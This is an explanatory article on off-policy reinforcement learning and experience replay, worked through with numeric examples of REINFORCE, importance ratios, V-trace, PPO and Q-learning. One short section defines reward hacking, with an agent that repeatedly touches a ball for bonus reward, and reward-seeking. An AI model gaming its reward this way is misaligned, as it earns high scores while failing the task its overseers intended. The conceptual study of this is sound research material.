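# Off-policy learning and experience replay: what is reinforced when the agent did not choose the action

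## What is off-policy learning, and why does it complicate the usual account of reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent takes an action in some situation, called the state. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. In off-policy learning, the agent learns from actions it did not choose, or would not necessarily choose now. These actions may come from an earlier version of the agent, another program, or a person.

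*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey, uses a toy problem in which an agent moves up or down a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state; an untrained policy might go up or down with equal probability everywhere. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted. The best policy here always goes down. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the return under that policy is 1 from the lowest middle cell, 0.9 from the next one up and 0.81 from the highest.

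### How reward changes a policy

One of the simplest ways to get from the untrained policy to the best one is a rule called REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After the agent has taken action a in state s and gone on to collect return G, the rule changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = η · G · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

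Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and η is a small positive number that sets the pace of learning. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) gives the direction in which to change each weight to make that action more probable in that state, and how quickly the probability would rise. The rule therefore makes the action the agent just took more likely, in proportion to how well things went afterwards.

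Suppose a single weight w sets the probability p of going down from the lowest middle cell, through the S-shaped logistic function. Williams shows that the gradient for this kind of unit is 1 − p if the agent went down and −p if it went up. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. If the agent then goes down and gets a return of 1, with η set to 1 (far too large in practice, but easy to follow), w rises by 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. Had the agent gone up and ended at the wrong end of the corridor, the return would have been 0 and w would not have changed. The full rule also allows the learner to subtract a baseline from the return, such as a running average of past rewards, so that a below-average result makes the action less likely.

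Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. That average is over actions the network draws using its current weights, so the proof does not apply when the actions come from somewhere else. Off-policy versions of the rule therefore often multiply each update by an importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that chose it.

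### Turner's account of what reward does

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to describe an agent trained this way as wanting reward. In the formula above, reward arrives after the action and multiplies a change to the weights. The formula does not require the policy to represent reward, let alone aim at it.

The post's main example is an agent that gets reward when a person presses a button, which the person does whenever the agent puts trash in a bin. While the agent is doing this, one part of its network presumably recognises the trash in the middle of the camera image and another starts the grasping movement. Reward strengthens those parts. Thoughts about the button played no role in producing the action, so on Turner's account there is no particular reason for the update to make the agent care about the button. But if an agent already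 acts on thoughts such as "this will be rewarding", reward strengthens those thoughts too, and Turner calls this seemingly the most direct path to an agent that pursues reward. Turner concludes that reward can become an agent's goal but need not, and that it probably will not be the main one. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

Two later notes narrow the post's claims. The one from September 2023 limits them to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. The one from November 2022 matters more here. Turner had originally written that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever was going on in the network before the reward. In the note, Turner withdraws this as a general claim and says instead that reward makes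 certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. But the post still contains the older idea ("what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it"), and people tend to remember that version.

This is also the version that off-policy learning complicates most. In the trash example, the computations that led to the reward and the weights that the update can change belong to the same network. But if a person operates the robot's arm by remote control and the robot learns from the recording, whatever led to the reward happened in the person's head, which a gradient update can't change. The update still changes something in the robot's network, but "the computations that led to the reward" no longer describes what changes.

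### On-policy, off-policy and offline

*Part 2*, a chapter of OpenAI's 2018 introductory course, defines a method as on-policy if each update uses only data collected while acting under the most recent version of the policy. Taken strictly, this means the data can be used for only one update, because the update produces a new policy. An off-policy method can use data from any point in training, regardless of how the agent was choosing its actions at the time. Murphy classifies REINFORCE and PPO as on-policy. Q-learning is the standard off-policy example. Its network learns to estimate the return each action would lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

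Off-policy learning involves two policies. In the usual terms, given in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the behaviour policy chose the actions in the data and the target policy is the one being learned. The textbook describes on-policy methods as generally simpler and more reliable, and off-policy methods as attractive because they can use almost any data, including recordings of people or of conventional controllers that do not learn.

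Offline learning is the extreme case, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and no new interaction with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, points out that most off-policy algorithms still collect new experience while they train. An agent that is still acting can try an action it has overrated and discover the error, but an offline learner must rely on whatever its dataset contains.

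There are a good many ways for a training set to end up with actions that the current policy did not choose. The mildest is exploration noise. The game-playing system DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, normally takes the action it rates highest, but with some probability it picks one at random. That probability was 1 at the very start of training, fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and stayed there. The target policy is the one that always takes the top-rated action, so even late in training about one decision in ten came from a random draw. (Randomness alone does not make learning off-policy. A REINFORCE agent also takes unlikely actions, but it draws them from the very policy that the update adjusts.)

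Off-policy data can also come from older versions of the same network, whose actions may differ from the current policy's only slightly, or completely if much training has gone by. Other sources are agents that may have been built differently or trained for something else, and human demonstrators, whose choices can depend on things the agent cannot perceive. Supervisors who override an agent produce a mixed record. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, for example, the car's own driving led to the situation, but the human chose the action. Language models add a case with no close parallel in games. A developer can have a model write an answer with a special instruction in its prompt, then train the same model on that answer with the instruction removed. The answer is off-policy even though the weights are identical, because a policy is a rule for acting in a given situation, and the prompt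 is part of the situation. Without the instruction, the model might almost never have written that text.

### Experience replay

Off-policy data most often comes from the agent's own past, and the technique for using it is experience replay. Lin proposed it in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) because learning algorithms of the time used each experience for one adjustment and then threw it away. This was wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others can be had only by damaging the robot. Lin's agents instead stored the state, action, next state and reward from each step, and presented these records to the learning algorithm again as if they were new experiences.

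Replay also moves credit backwards faster. Many algorithms use bootstrapping, meaning they train the estimate for one state partly on the learner's own estimate for the next. In the corridor, an agent that walks down from the top middle cell for the first time raises only its estimate for the lowest middle cell, because the estimates below the other two cells were still zero when it updated them. It needs three such walks to raise its estimate for the top middle cell. If it stores the first walk and replays the steps in reverse order, one walk can be enough.

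Lin was already wary of replaying actions that the current policy would be unlikely to choose. In experiments in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent had to find food and avoid four enemies, the agents replayed only actions that their current policy would still choose with some minimum probability. For agents that estimated how good their current policy was, the best threshold was about 0.2. If such an agent has since learned to make a good move in some state, replaying the bad move it used to make there lowers its estimate of that state's value. The Q-learning agents were much less sensitive to the threshold. Values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked about equally well, but the agents performed badly with no threshold.

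Lin used the same procedure for teaching. The agent stored a teacher's demonstration as another sequence of steps to replay, normally under the same filter. If a demonstrated action led to a state that the agent now rated as bad, the agent became less likely to take that action, rather than simply copying it. Lin could therefore argue that a teacher need not be an expert.

Two decades later, DQN made replay a standard part of the field, for partly different reasons. Mnih and colleagues trained one network design on seven Atari games from raw screen images, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. They too wanted to use each step of experience in many updates. But neural networks also learn best from varied and roughly independent examples, and successive frames of a game are nearly the same. DQN therefore kept the latest million frames and trained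 on random batches of 32 steps. This also damped a feedback loop between the network's choices and its training data. If the network currently rates moving left highest, new data comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and if that rating flips, so does the data. The buffer changes more slowly because it holds data from many past versions of the network.

DQN sampled uniformly from its buffer, with no counterpart to Lin's filter. An action that the current network gave the lowest value was as likely to be used for training as one it would choose again. At the end of the ten-million-frame training run, the oldest material in the buffer came from the network as it was when a tenth of the run remained. Mnih and colleagues stated that replay makes off-policy learning necessary, and gave this as their reason for choosing Q-learning. Recent textbooks, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning*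 (2026) and *Learning to Play* (2026), still justify replay in much the same terms.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking and reward hacking are easily confused. Reward-seeking is choosing actions because of a belief about what the reward process or the grader will reward. Reward hacking is getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and so might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The agent could do this out of habit, without any idea that it is being scored, and REINFORCE would easily build that habit. A model that writes correct code only because it expects the grader to check for correctness is seeking reward without hacking it.

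Turner's term "reward optimizer" is close to reward-seeking but not identical. A reward optimizer reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This is a test of behaviour, and Turner notes that an agent could pass it without explicitly representing reward. Reward-seeking, as defined here, depends on why the agent makes that choice, which is harder to observe.

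### Which actions, and which computations

Asking what an update strengthens raises two questions. One is about behaviour, namely which actions get the credit, and the answer depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE raises the probability of the recorded action when the return is positive. Q-learning revises the estimated return of the recorded action, but another action may still have the highest estimate, so an agent can learn a good deal from an action and still never take it.

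When an algorithm trains on a stored step, it changes computations in the current network without reconstructing the process that originally chose the action. It feeds the stored state through the current network and calculates how each weight affects the output for that action. This makes little difference in ordinary on-policy learning, because the network that chose the action is also the one being updated. In off-policy learning, the action may have been chosen by an entirely different system or by a person.

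In the formula Williams derived for a simple unit with several inputs, a rewarded action changes the weight on each input in proportion to how active that input is. Suppose two inputs are on in the lowest corridor cell, one that responds only to that cell and one that is on everywhere, and a person who has seen a map steers the agent down. Both weights rise by the same amount. The weights on inputs that are off do not change, and no input represents the map, which was the person's whole reason for going down. The agent becomes more likely to go down in that cell, as it should, but also in every other cell, because the second input is always on. The two weights would rise in the same way if the agent had chosen to go down itself, even if one of them had been zero and contributed nothing to that choice.

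## What does a policy-gradient update strengthen when another policy chose the action?

REINFORCE computes its update from the state, the recorded action and the return that followed, regardless of who or what chose the action. An engineer can therefore run the same code on another policy's data and get a well-defined update to the learner's weights. But Williams's guarantee that the update will, on average, increase expected reward no longer holds.

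### Credit runs through the learner's own weights

A policy that chooses among a few actions usually computes one number, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so raising one action's logit makes that action more likely and every other action less likely. Suppose two features (outputs of earlier parts of the network) feed the logit for an action B, and in some state their activities are 1 and 0.2. When B is the recorded action, the gradient for each feature's weight is the feature's activity times 1 − π(B), where π(B) is the learner's current probability of choosing B. The gradient is therefore 1 − π(B) for the first weight and 0.2 × (1 − π(B)) for the second. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, give the general form, which is the recorded action's features minus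 the average features of all the actions, weighted by their current probabilities.

If π(B) is 0.1, the gradient is 0.9 for the first weight and 0.18 for the second. This five-to-one ratio doesn't depend on the return or the learning rate.

Suppose that, for Turner's robot that puts trash in a bin, B is closing the gripper, and a person chose it by remote control. The strong feature responds to trash in the middle of the image, and the weak one responds to an open lid on the bin. The operator may have closed the gripper because the lid was open or because a colleague shouted, but either way the update gives the trash feature five times as much credit as the lid feature.

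The same logic applies to earlier layers, except that the gradient for a weight inside the trash detector also depends on the strength of the connection from the detector to B's logit. If that connection is strong and positive, rewarding B also trains the detector to respond more strongly to images like this one. If the connection is zero, the update strengthens the connection but leaves the detector unchanged. Training on a recorded action therefore mainly strengthens features the learner already has, especially those that already affect that action.

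*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes this gradient term as attributing the reward to the parameters that produced the action. Like Turner's older wording, this description is accurate only when the network being updated chose the action. When another policy chose it, the term shows how to change the network's parameters to make the recorded action more likely.

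As in the corridor, the weights would change in the same way if the learner had chosen B itself. The difference is in how often each action appears in the data. An on-policy learner with π(B) at 0.1 chooses B a tenth of the time, and anything in the network that favours B makes it choose B more often, so the learner keeps testing its own tendencies against the rewards. In a recording, B appears as often as the behaviour policy chose it, regardless of how likely the learner was to choose it.

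### One choice between two actions

How much that matters is easiest to see with a learner that has a single choice to make. Action A pays 1 and action B pays 2. The learner picks B with probability 0.1, and the behaviour policy, written μ, picks it with probability 0.5. Each recorded B raises B's logit by 2 × 0.9. Each recorded A lowers it by 1 × 0.1, because A's reward is positive too and a more likely A leaves less room for B. Multiplying by how often each action appears gives the expected push on B's logit, before the learning rate:

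On-policy: 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09

Off-policy, uncorrected: 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

When the learner rarely tries B, the off-policy data pushes it in the right direction, more than nine times as hard as its own data would. But once the learner picks B 90% of the time, the uncorrected push is 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, or −0.35. Training now makes B less likely even though it is still the better action, because the recording keeps supplying As that the learner would now rarely choose, and each of them earned a positive reward.

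The updates toward A and B balance when the learner picks B with probability 2/3. In general, with positive rewards and no baseline, each action's probability ends up proportional to how often the behaviour policy chose it times its reward, here 0.5 × 1 for A and 0.5 × 2 for B. In on-policy training, the expected push toward B is π(B) × (1 − π(B)), which stays positive until the learner always picks B.

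If the behaviour policy picks B only 10% of the time, the products are 0.9 and 0.2, and uncorrected training settles with B at about 0.18. The same thing happens to an agent that starts with this policy and keeps training on the data it collected at the start. Its first update is correct because the learner and the behaviour policy are still identical. But the push towards B fades as the learner's policy changes, and it reaches zero at about 0.18, before the agent has made most of the possible improvement.

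The uncorrected rule therefore trains the learner to imitate the actions in the data, and more strongly for actions with higher rewards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) shows the connection with image classification. If the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label, raising the log-probability of rewarded actions is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a network to copy labelled answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, when all rewards are positive, the uncorrected rule moves the learner towards a reward-weighted version of the policy that supplied the data.

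A learner that imitates in this way can still outperform the behaviour policy. In the example, the behaviour policy earns 1.5 on average and the learner earns 1.67. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the trained learner is never worse than the behaviour policy as long as the baseline is below the behaviour policy's average reward. They also show what happens when the trained learner becomes the behaviour policy for another round. In the two-action case, each round doubles the odds of B, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.8 and then 0.89. Starting from 0.1, it takes four rounds to pass one half. With fresh data each round, the learner gets most of the way to where on-policy training would have taken it, but more slowly.

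### The baseline starts to matter

Subtracting a baseline from every reward changes the policy that off-policy training converges to, whereas on-policy it changes the noise in the updates but not their expected value. With a baseline of 1 in the 50–50 example, A's reward becomes 0 and the learner copies only the Bs, so it ends up always choosing B. With a baseline of −1, the rewards become 2 and 3, and the probability of B settles at 0.6. As the baseline falls further, the difference between the rewards matters less and the learner's policy approaches the behaviour policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets a lowered baseline similarly, as an extra term that makes a language model imitate responses from an older version of itself.

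A high baseline can lead the learner to the best action when there are only two actions, but it can fail with three. Suppose actions A, B and C give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the behaviour policy picks them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, for an average reward of 1.55. If the baseline equals that average, a common choice, the analysis by Arnal and colleagues implies that all the probability ends up on the action with the largest product of its frequency and the amount by which its reward exceeds the baseline. That product is about 0.20 for B (0.45 × 0.45) and 0.07 for C (0.05 × 1.45), so the learner settles permanently on B and drops C, even though the data contains it. Arnal and colleagues call this premature convergence and recommend setting the baseline somewhat below the average when the data is off-policy.

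### Importance weighting

The standard correction starts from the quantity that on-policy training would estimate, which is the sum over actions of

π(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. The recording supplies actions with frequency μ(a) instead. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ(a) · [π(a) / μ(a)] · r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

So the learner can use actions from the behaviour policy as long as it multiplies each update by the importance ratio, π(a)/μ(a). In the example the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A. B appears in the recording five times as often as the learner would choose it, and each B now counts for a fifth as much. The expected push becomes

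0.5 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09

which is the on-policy value. The learner again moves all the way to B, even if the behaviour policy picks B only a tenth of the time.

The correction removes the bias, but it also removes the benefit of learning from actions the learner would rarely choose. If the learner gives B a probability of 0.001, the uncorrected push is close to 1 and the corrected one is 0.001. The learner then gains almost nothing from a demonstration of a good action it would almost never try, and learns as slowly as it would with on-policy training. Le Roux and colleagues give this as a reason why the exact correction is not always desirable.

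The ratio also doesn't change how credit is divided between the features. It multiplies the whole gradient for a recorded action, so the trash feature still gets five times as much credit as the lid feature. Reweighting can make the data look, on average, as if the learner had chosen the actions, but it can't recover the operator's reasons for choosing them.

### Where the correction runs out

Long sequences are the best-known problem. Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times in a row and receives its reward only at the end. The ratio for the whole sequence is the product of ten ratios, each 0.2 or 1.8. A sequence with five As and five Bs gets a weight of about 0.006. A sequence of ten As gets a weight of 357, but the behaviour policy produces one only about once in a thousand tries. The weights average 1, so the correction is right on average, but their variance is about 140. At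 twenty steps it is about 19,800. With a realistic amount of data, most weights will be near zero, and occasionally a single sequence will outweigh all the others.

There is no easy way to do without the long product. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, consider a broad family of rules that reweight whole sequences and subtract a baseline, and ask when the expected update is exactly zero at the best policy, so that training would leave that policy alone. Setting aside rewards that happen to equal the baseline, they prove that the weights must then be proportional to the full product of ratios. The uncorrected rule fails the test in the two-action example: when the learner always picks B, the recorded As still exert a push of −0.5. (The condition is a strict one. With a baseline of 1.5 the rule fails it too, yet still ends with B every time, because the leftover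 push points further towards B.)

Cao and colleagues find one exception, when the learner is penalised for straying from a fixed reference policy. At the optimum of that problem, reward minus penalty is the same for every action, so with that value as the baseline, no recorded action changes the policy, regardless of which policy chose it. But the penalty also changes which policy is optimal. If the reference policy is the learner's starting point and the penalty has a weight of 1, the optimal policy picks B only 23% of the time.

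A ratio also cannot correct for actions that are missing from the data. If the behaviour policy never picks B, there is no recorded B to weight. The recorded As, each with a ratio of 0.9, together push B's logit down by 0.09, so the learner comes to avoid an action that was never tried. Degris and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the behaviour policy gives every action a minimum probability in every state, but human demonstrators don't usually meet that assumption.

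The full product of ratios also corrects for differences in which states the two policies visit, since the ratios from earlier steps account for how likely the learner was to reach each state. To avoid the variance, many methods keep only the current action's ratio, which leaves the learner training on the behaviour policy's distribution of states. Suppose a network is too simple to tell two states apart. In state X, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing; in state Y, going right earns 2 and going left earns nothing. If the behaviour policy spent 90% of its time in X but the learner would spend 90% of its time in Y, left has the higher average reward in the data, at 0.9 against 0.2, while right would be better for the learner, at 1.8 against 0.1. The update would still favour left even with exact ratios for the current action, because those ratios don't correct for how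 often each state appears in the data.

Degris and colleagues built this weighting into the objective of their Off-PAC algorithm, which maximises the learner's expected return averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits. Off-PAC updates the policy with a one-step ratio and omits the part of the gradient that captures how changing the policy affects the value of later actions, because this is hard to estimate from off-policy data. The paper gave theorems to justify the omission, but after Hamid Reza Maei pointed out a mistake, an erratum restricted them to tabular policies, which have separate weights for every state. In a neural network, an update that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another, so it matters how much each state counts in the objective.

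Off-PAC's proof has a gap, and *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives a simple problem in which the method converges to the wrong solution. The paper's own method finds the right one by also giving weight to the states that the learner's policy would go on to reach from those in the data. A later paper, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021), adds that weighting states by the behaviour policy's visits is not appropriate for tasks divided into episodes.

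No weighting helps with states that never occur in the data. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of recordings from expert drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. A network trained on them lets the car drift a little, into a position that no expert was ever in, and makes a worse mistake from there.

### Capping the ratio

Most methods accept some bias to reduce variance. The simplest way is to truncate the ratio, usually at 1. In the example, B keeps its ratio of 0.2 and A's falls from 1.8 to 1, so the push becomes 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. This is above the correct value of 0.09 because the As now count for less than they should, but it is much closer than the earlier 0.85.

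The cap has a second effect in methods that use a critic, a network that estimates the return the policy will collect from each state. The critic learns from off-policy data too, and needs its own correction. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced a widely used one called V-trace, for a system in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. By the time the experience arrives, the learner may be several updates ahead of the policy that produced it. V-trace multiplies each error in the critic's predictions by a truncated ratio. As a result, the critic ends up evaluating neither the learner nor the behaviour policy, but a policy in between, which picks each action with a probability proportional to

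min(c · μ(a), π(a))

where c is the cap. With c at 1, this is min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1 for B and min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5 for A, so the in-between policy picks B one time in six. The critic would predict an average reward of 1.17, when the learner really earns 1.10 and the behaviour policy 1.50. A cap of 1.8 or more would make the estimate exact here, and a cap near zero would turn it into an estimate for the behaviour policy. V-trace also truncates the ratios that carry credit back over several steps, with a separate cap. That one affects how fast the critic learns but not what it converges to.

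The experiments in *IMPALA* show that off-policy correction is worth doing. They compared methods on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional first-person games, with and without a replay buffer that supplied older data for half of every training batch. On a task about finding goals in a small maze, V-trace scored 229 without replay and 251 with it, while uncorrected training scored 95 and 85. In a laser-tag game, V-trace scored 31 without replay and 35 with it, while uncorrected training scored 5 and 3. Replay improved V-trace and worsened uncorrected training on all five tasks. These scores are averages over the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, which inflates every method's scores, though presumably without reversing a gap this large. Correcting the policy update but not the critic scored close to V-trace without replay, but fell behind it on four of the five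 tasks when replay was added.

A cap of 1 also worked better than 10 or 100, although higher caps are less biased. Theory does not explain this success very well. The proof that V-trace converges is for the tabular case, and *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that even with simple function approximation, V-trace has the same stability problems as ordinary importance weighting.

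More recent work designs policies that lie between the behaviour policy and the learner's. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (He, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of following the learner's policy for a random number of steps and then reverting to the behaviour policy. It compares this with choosing between the two policies at every step. In one of its examples, the behaviour policy prefers a slow lane that gives a reward of 0.01 per step, and the learner prefers a fast lane that gives 1 per step but ends in a penalty of 15. If changing lanes reduces the reward, choosing at every step does badly because it keeps switching, while a single excursion into the fast lane does better than either original policy. On standard robot-control benchmarks, however, the two approaches traded speed against stability about equally well.

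PPO also limits the ratio, but mainly to keep training close to on-policy rather than to learn from distant data. Its objective is the reward times either the ratio or the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, whichever product is smaller. Once a rewarded action is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy, the objective is flat and the action contributes no gradient, whereas a truncated ratio would still give it a weight of 1. In the example, the As have a ratio of 1.8 and drop out, while the Bs contribute 0.18 as before. PPO normally starts with the learner and the behaviour policy identical. If both pick B half the time, the learner's probability of B climbs to about 0.6 and stops there until it gets new data. Le Roux and colleagues found that PPO made little progress when they kept training on one batch of a language model's answers. *ASymPO* (2026) points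 out that the clip also helps to keep rewarded and penalised answers in balance, which gets harder as the data ages.

The table below applies each rule to the raw rewards, with no baseline. The pushes are calculated for an action that has probability 0.1 under the learner and 0.5 under the behaviour policy.

| Rule | Expected push on B's logit | Final probability of B if the behaviour policy picks it 50% of the time | The same, if it picks B 10% of the time |
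|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Full importance ratio | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio capped at 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.20 |
| PPO, clipped at 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The capped ratio reaches only 0.20, although it reaches 1 in the previous column. When the behaviour policy rarely picks B, the ratio for B should rise well above 1 as the learner improves, to make up for B's rarity. The cap prevents that, so the rule does hardly better than no correction. Subtracting the learner's own average reward as a baseline prevents this failure, and the policy update in *IMPALA* subtracts the critic's estimate.

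### What negative reward does to an unlikely action

All of these rewards were positive. Subtract 3 from each, so that A pays −2 and B pays −1. B is still better by 1, and the on-policy push on its logit is still 0.09. But the uncorrected off-policy push is now

0.5 × (−1) × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.1) = −0.45 + 0.10 = −0.35

The learner moves away from B, the better action, and ends up always choosing A if training continues. Each recorded B lowers the probability of B, and each recorded A lowers the probability of A, but the Bs have a larger effect because the learner gives B a low probability. If the probability of B starts above 1/3, the learner moves toward always choosing B instead.

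The cause is the factor 1 − π(a), which is close to its maximum when an action is improbable. Suppose the recording also contains an action C with a reward of −1, and the learner gives C a probability of 0.001. Every recorded C lowers C's logit by 0.999. C has almost no probability left to lose, but the update also raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, by about 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. So the main effect on behaviour is to strengthen whatever the learner already preferred, regardless of how it performed. Later Cs lower the logit just as much, and Le Roux and colleagues show that the learner's objective has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the logit heads towards minus infinity. In a neural network the same weights serve many other states, so these updates damage behaviour there too. When Le Roux and colleagues trained a language model this way, it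 improved at first and then collapsed, giving mostly unusable answers.

On-policy learners avoid this automatically. An action with a probability of 0.001 is chosen about once in a thousand tries, so the expected push shrinks with the probability. An importance ratio has the same effect on recorded data. If the behaviour policy picks C a tenth of the time and the learner's probability of picking it is 0.001, each C gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and the weight keeps falling as the learner's probability falls.

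Le Roux and colleagues therefore treat positive and negative rewards differently. Their rule weights penalised actions by the ratio, capped at 1, so that their influence can shrink to zero. It gives rewarded actions a full weight of 1, so that the learner can quickly pick up a good action it would rarely have tried. But which actions count as rewarded depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. In the 50–50 example, payoffs of 1 and 2 make their rule identical to the uncorrected one, so it settles at a 2/3 probability of B, whereas with payoffs of −1 and 1 it converges to always choosing B.

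## What does Q-learning from a replay buffer strengthen?

Unlike REINFORCE, Q-learning changes the agent's choices only by adjusting a prediction, Q(s, a). This is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and making the best choices from then on.

### The update, term by term

In the simplest case, the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and action. For a stored step from state s to state s′, with action a and reward r, it changes one entry:

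Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and γ is the discount. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under the learner's current estimates. If the episode ended with this step, the target is the reward alone. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the prediction error, and the step size α sets how much of that error the update removes.

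Sarsa, an on-policy method, differs from Q-learning in one term. Its target is r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent took next. Liu's *Q-Learning and Value-Based RL* compares the two rules. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy that is acting, including its random exploratory moves, while Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action, even if the data comes from a policy that often doesn't.

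The maximum in the target lets Q-learning use data from any source. Given the state and the action, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment, and the learner computes the rest of the target from its own estimates. The target is therefore the same whether a person, an old network or a coin flip chose the action, so the one-step rule needs no importance ratio. Stanford's lecture slides *Practical Deep RL Implementation Techniques* give the example of QT-Opt, a robotics system trained on stored data from all past experiments. Seven robots collected 580,000 grasps, and the trained system picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

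The data does need to cover the relevant actions. With a table, Q-learning reaches the correct values if the data keeps returning to every relevant state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If nobody ever tried some action, its entry stays wherever it started. (In a neural network the entry may drift, and errors on rarely seen actions are a serious problem for learning from someone else's data.)

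### A rewarded action can lose value

Suppose an agent estimates the value of going right in some state at 5 and going left at 4. It replays a step from the buffer in which it went right, received a reward of 1 and finished the episode. The target is 1 and the error is −4, so with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for going right drops to 3. The agent will now go left, even though going right earned a reward and the step contained no information about going left. REINFORCE without a baseline would have made going right more likely.

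A baseline of 5 would also have reversed the sign of the REINFORCE update, but Q-learning stops updating once its prediction is correct. Replaying the same step a thousand times only moves the estimate closer to the same target. In the earlier choice between A and B, uncorrected REINFORCE settled on a mixture that depended on the behaviour policy, while Q-learning correctly estimates the values as 1 and 2 and always chooses B. It still chooses B if 3 is subtracted from both rewards, since −1 is more than −2. When the values are stored in a table, Q-learning learns an action's value faster if the action appears more often in the data, but it learns the same value.

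### Credit for a route that nobody took

Q-learning can also combine pieces of different agents' experience. Suppose two agents have filled a buffer. The first started in state S, went left to state M and waited there, and the episode ended with no reward. The second reached M from somewhere else, took the action "go" and earned a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and the step size is 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

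Replaying the second agent's last step sets Q(M, go) to 10, while Q(M, wait) stays at 0. Replaying the first agent's step from S then gives

Q(S, left) = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, 0) = 9

The learner will now go left from S and then take "go", although nobody in the data did both.

Return-weighted REINFORCE does not reinforce "left", because the return that followed it was zero, and multiplying that return by an importance ratio still gives zero. Sarsa, using the recorded next action, also gives 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the buffer also contains an episode that goes right from S and earns 5, REINFORCE makes going right more likely, whereas Q-learning ranks left above right, with values of 9 and 5.

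As in the corridor, the order of replay matters. If the learner processes the step from S before it has learned about "go", the target is 0 and nothing changes. The buffer lets it return to that step later and assign a value it could not have worked out at the time. This is one sense in which Q-learning can, as noted in the Stanford slides, improve a policy without seeing a reward.

This is hard to describe as reinforcing the computations that led to reward, because the first agent's reasons for going left led to no reward and the second agent never faced that choice. The estimate of 9 combines a fact about the environment, that going left from S leads to M, with an estimate of M's value. It also assumes that M is the same state however an agent gets there. If the second agent had needed a key it picked up on the way, and the description of M left out the key, going left would be worth much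 less than 9.

### How DQN runs the update

DQN replaces the table with a network that takes the last four screen images and outputs one estimate for each action. After every four new steps of play, it draws a batch of 32 stored steps from its buffer, computes a target for each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and those targets. At this rate, it uses each stored step about eight times before the step drops out of the buffer.

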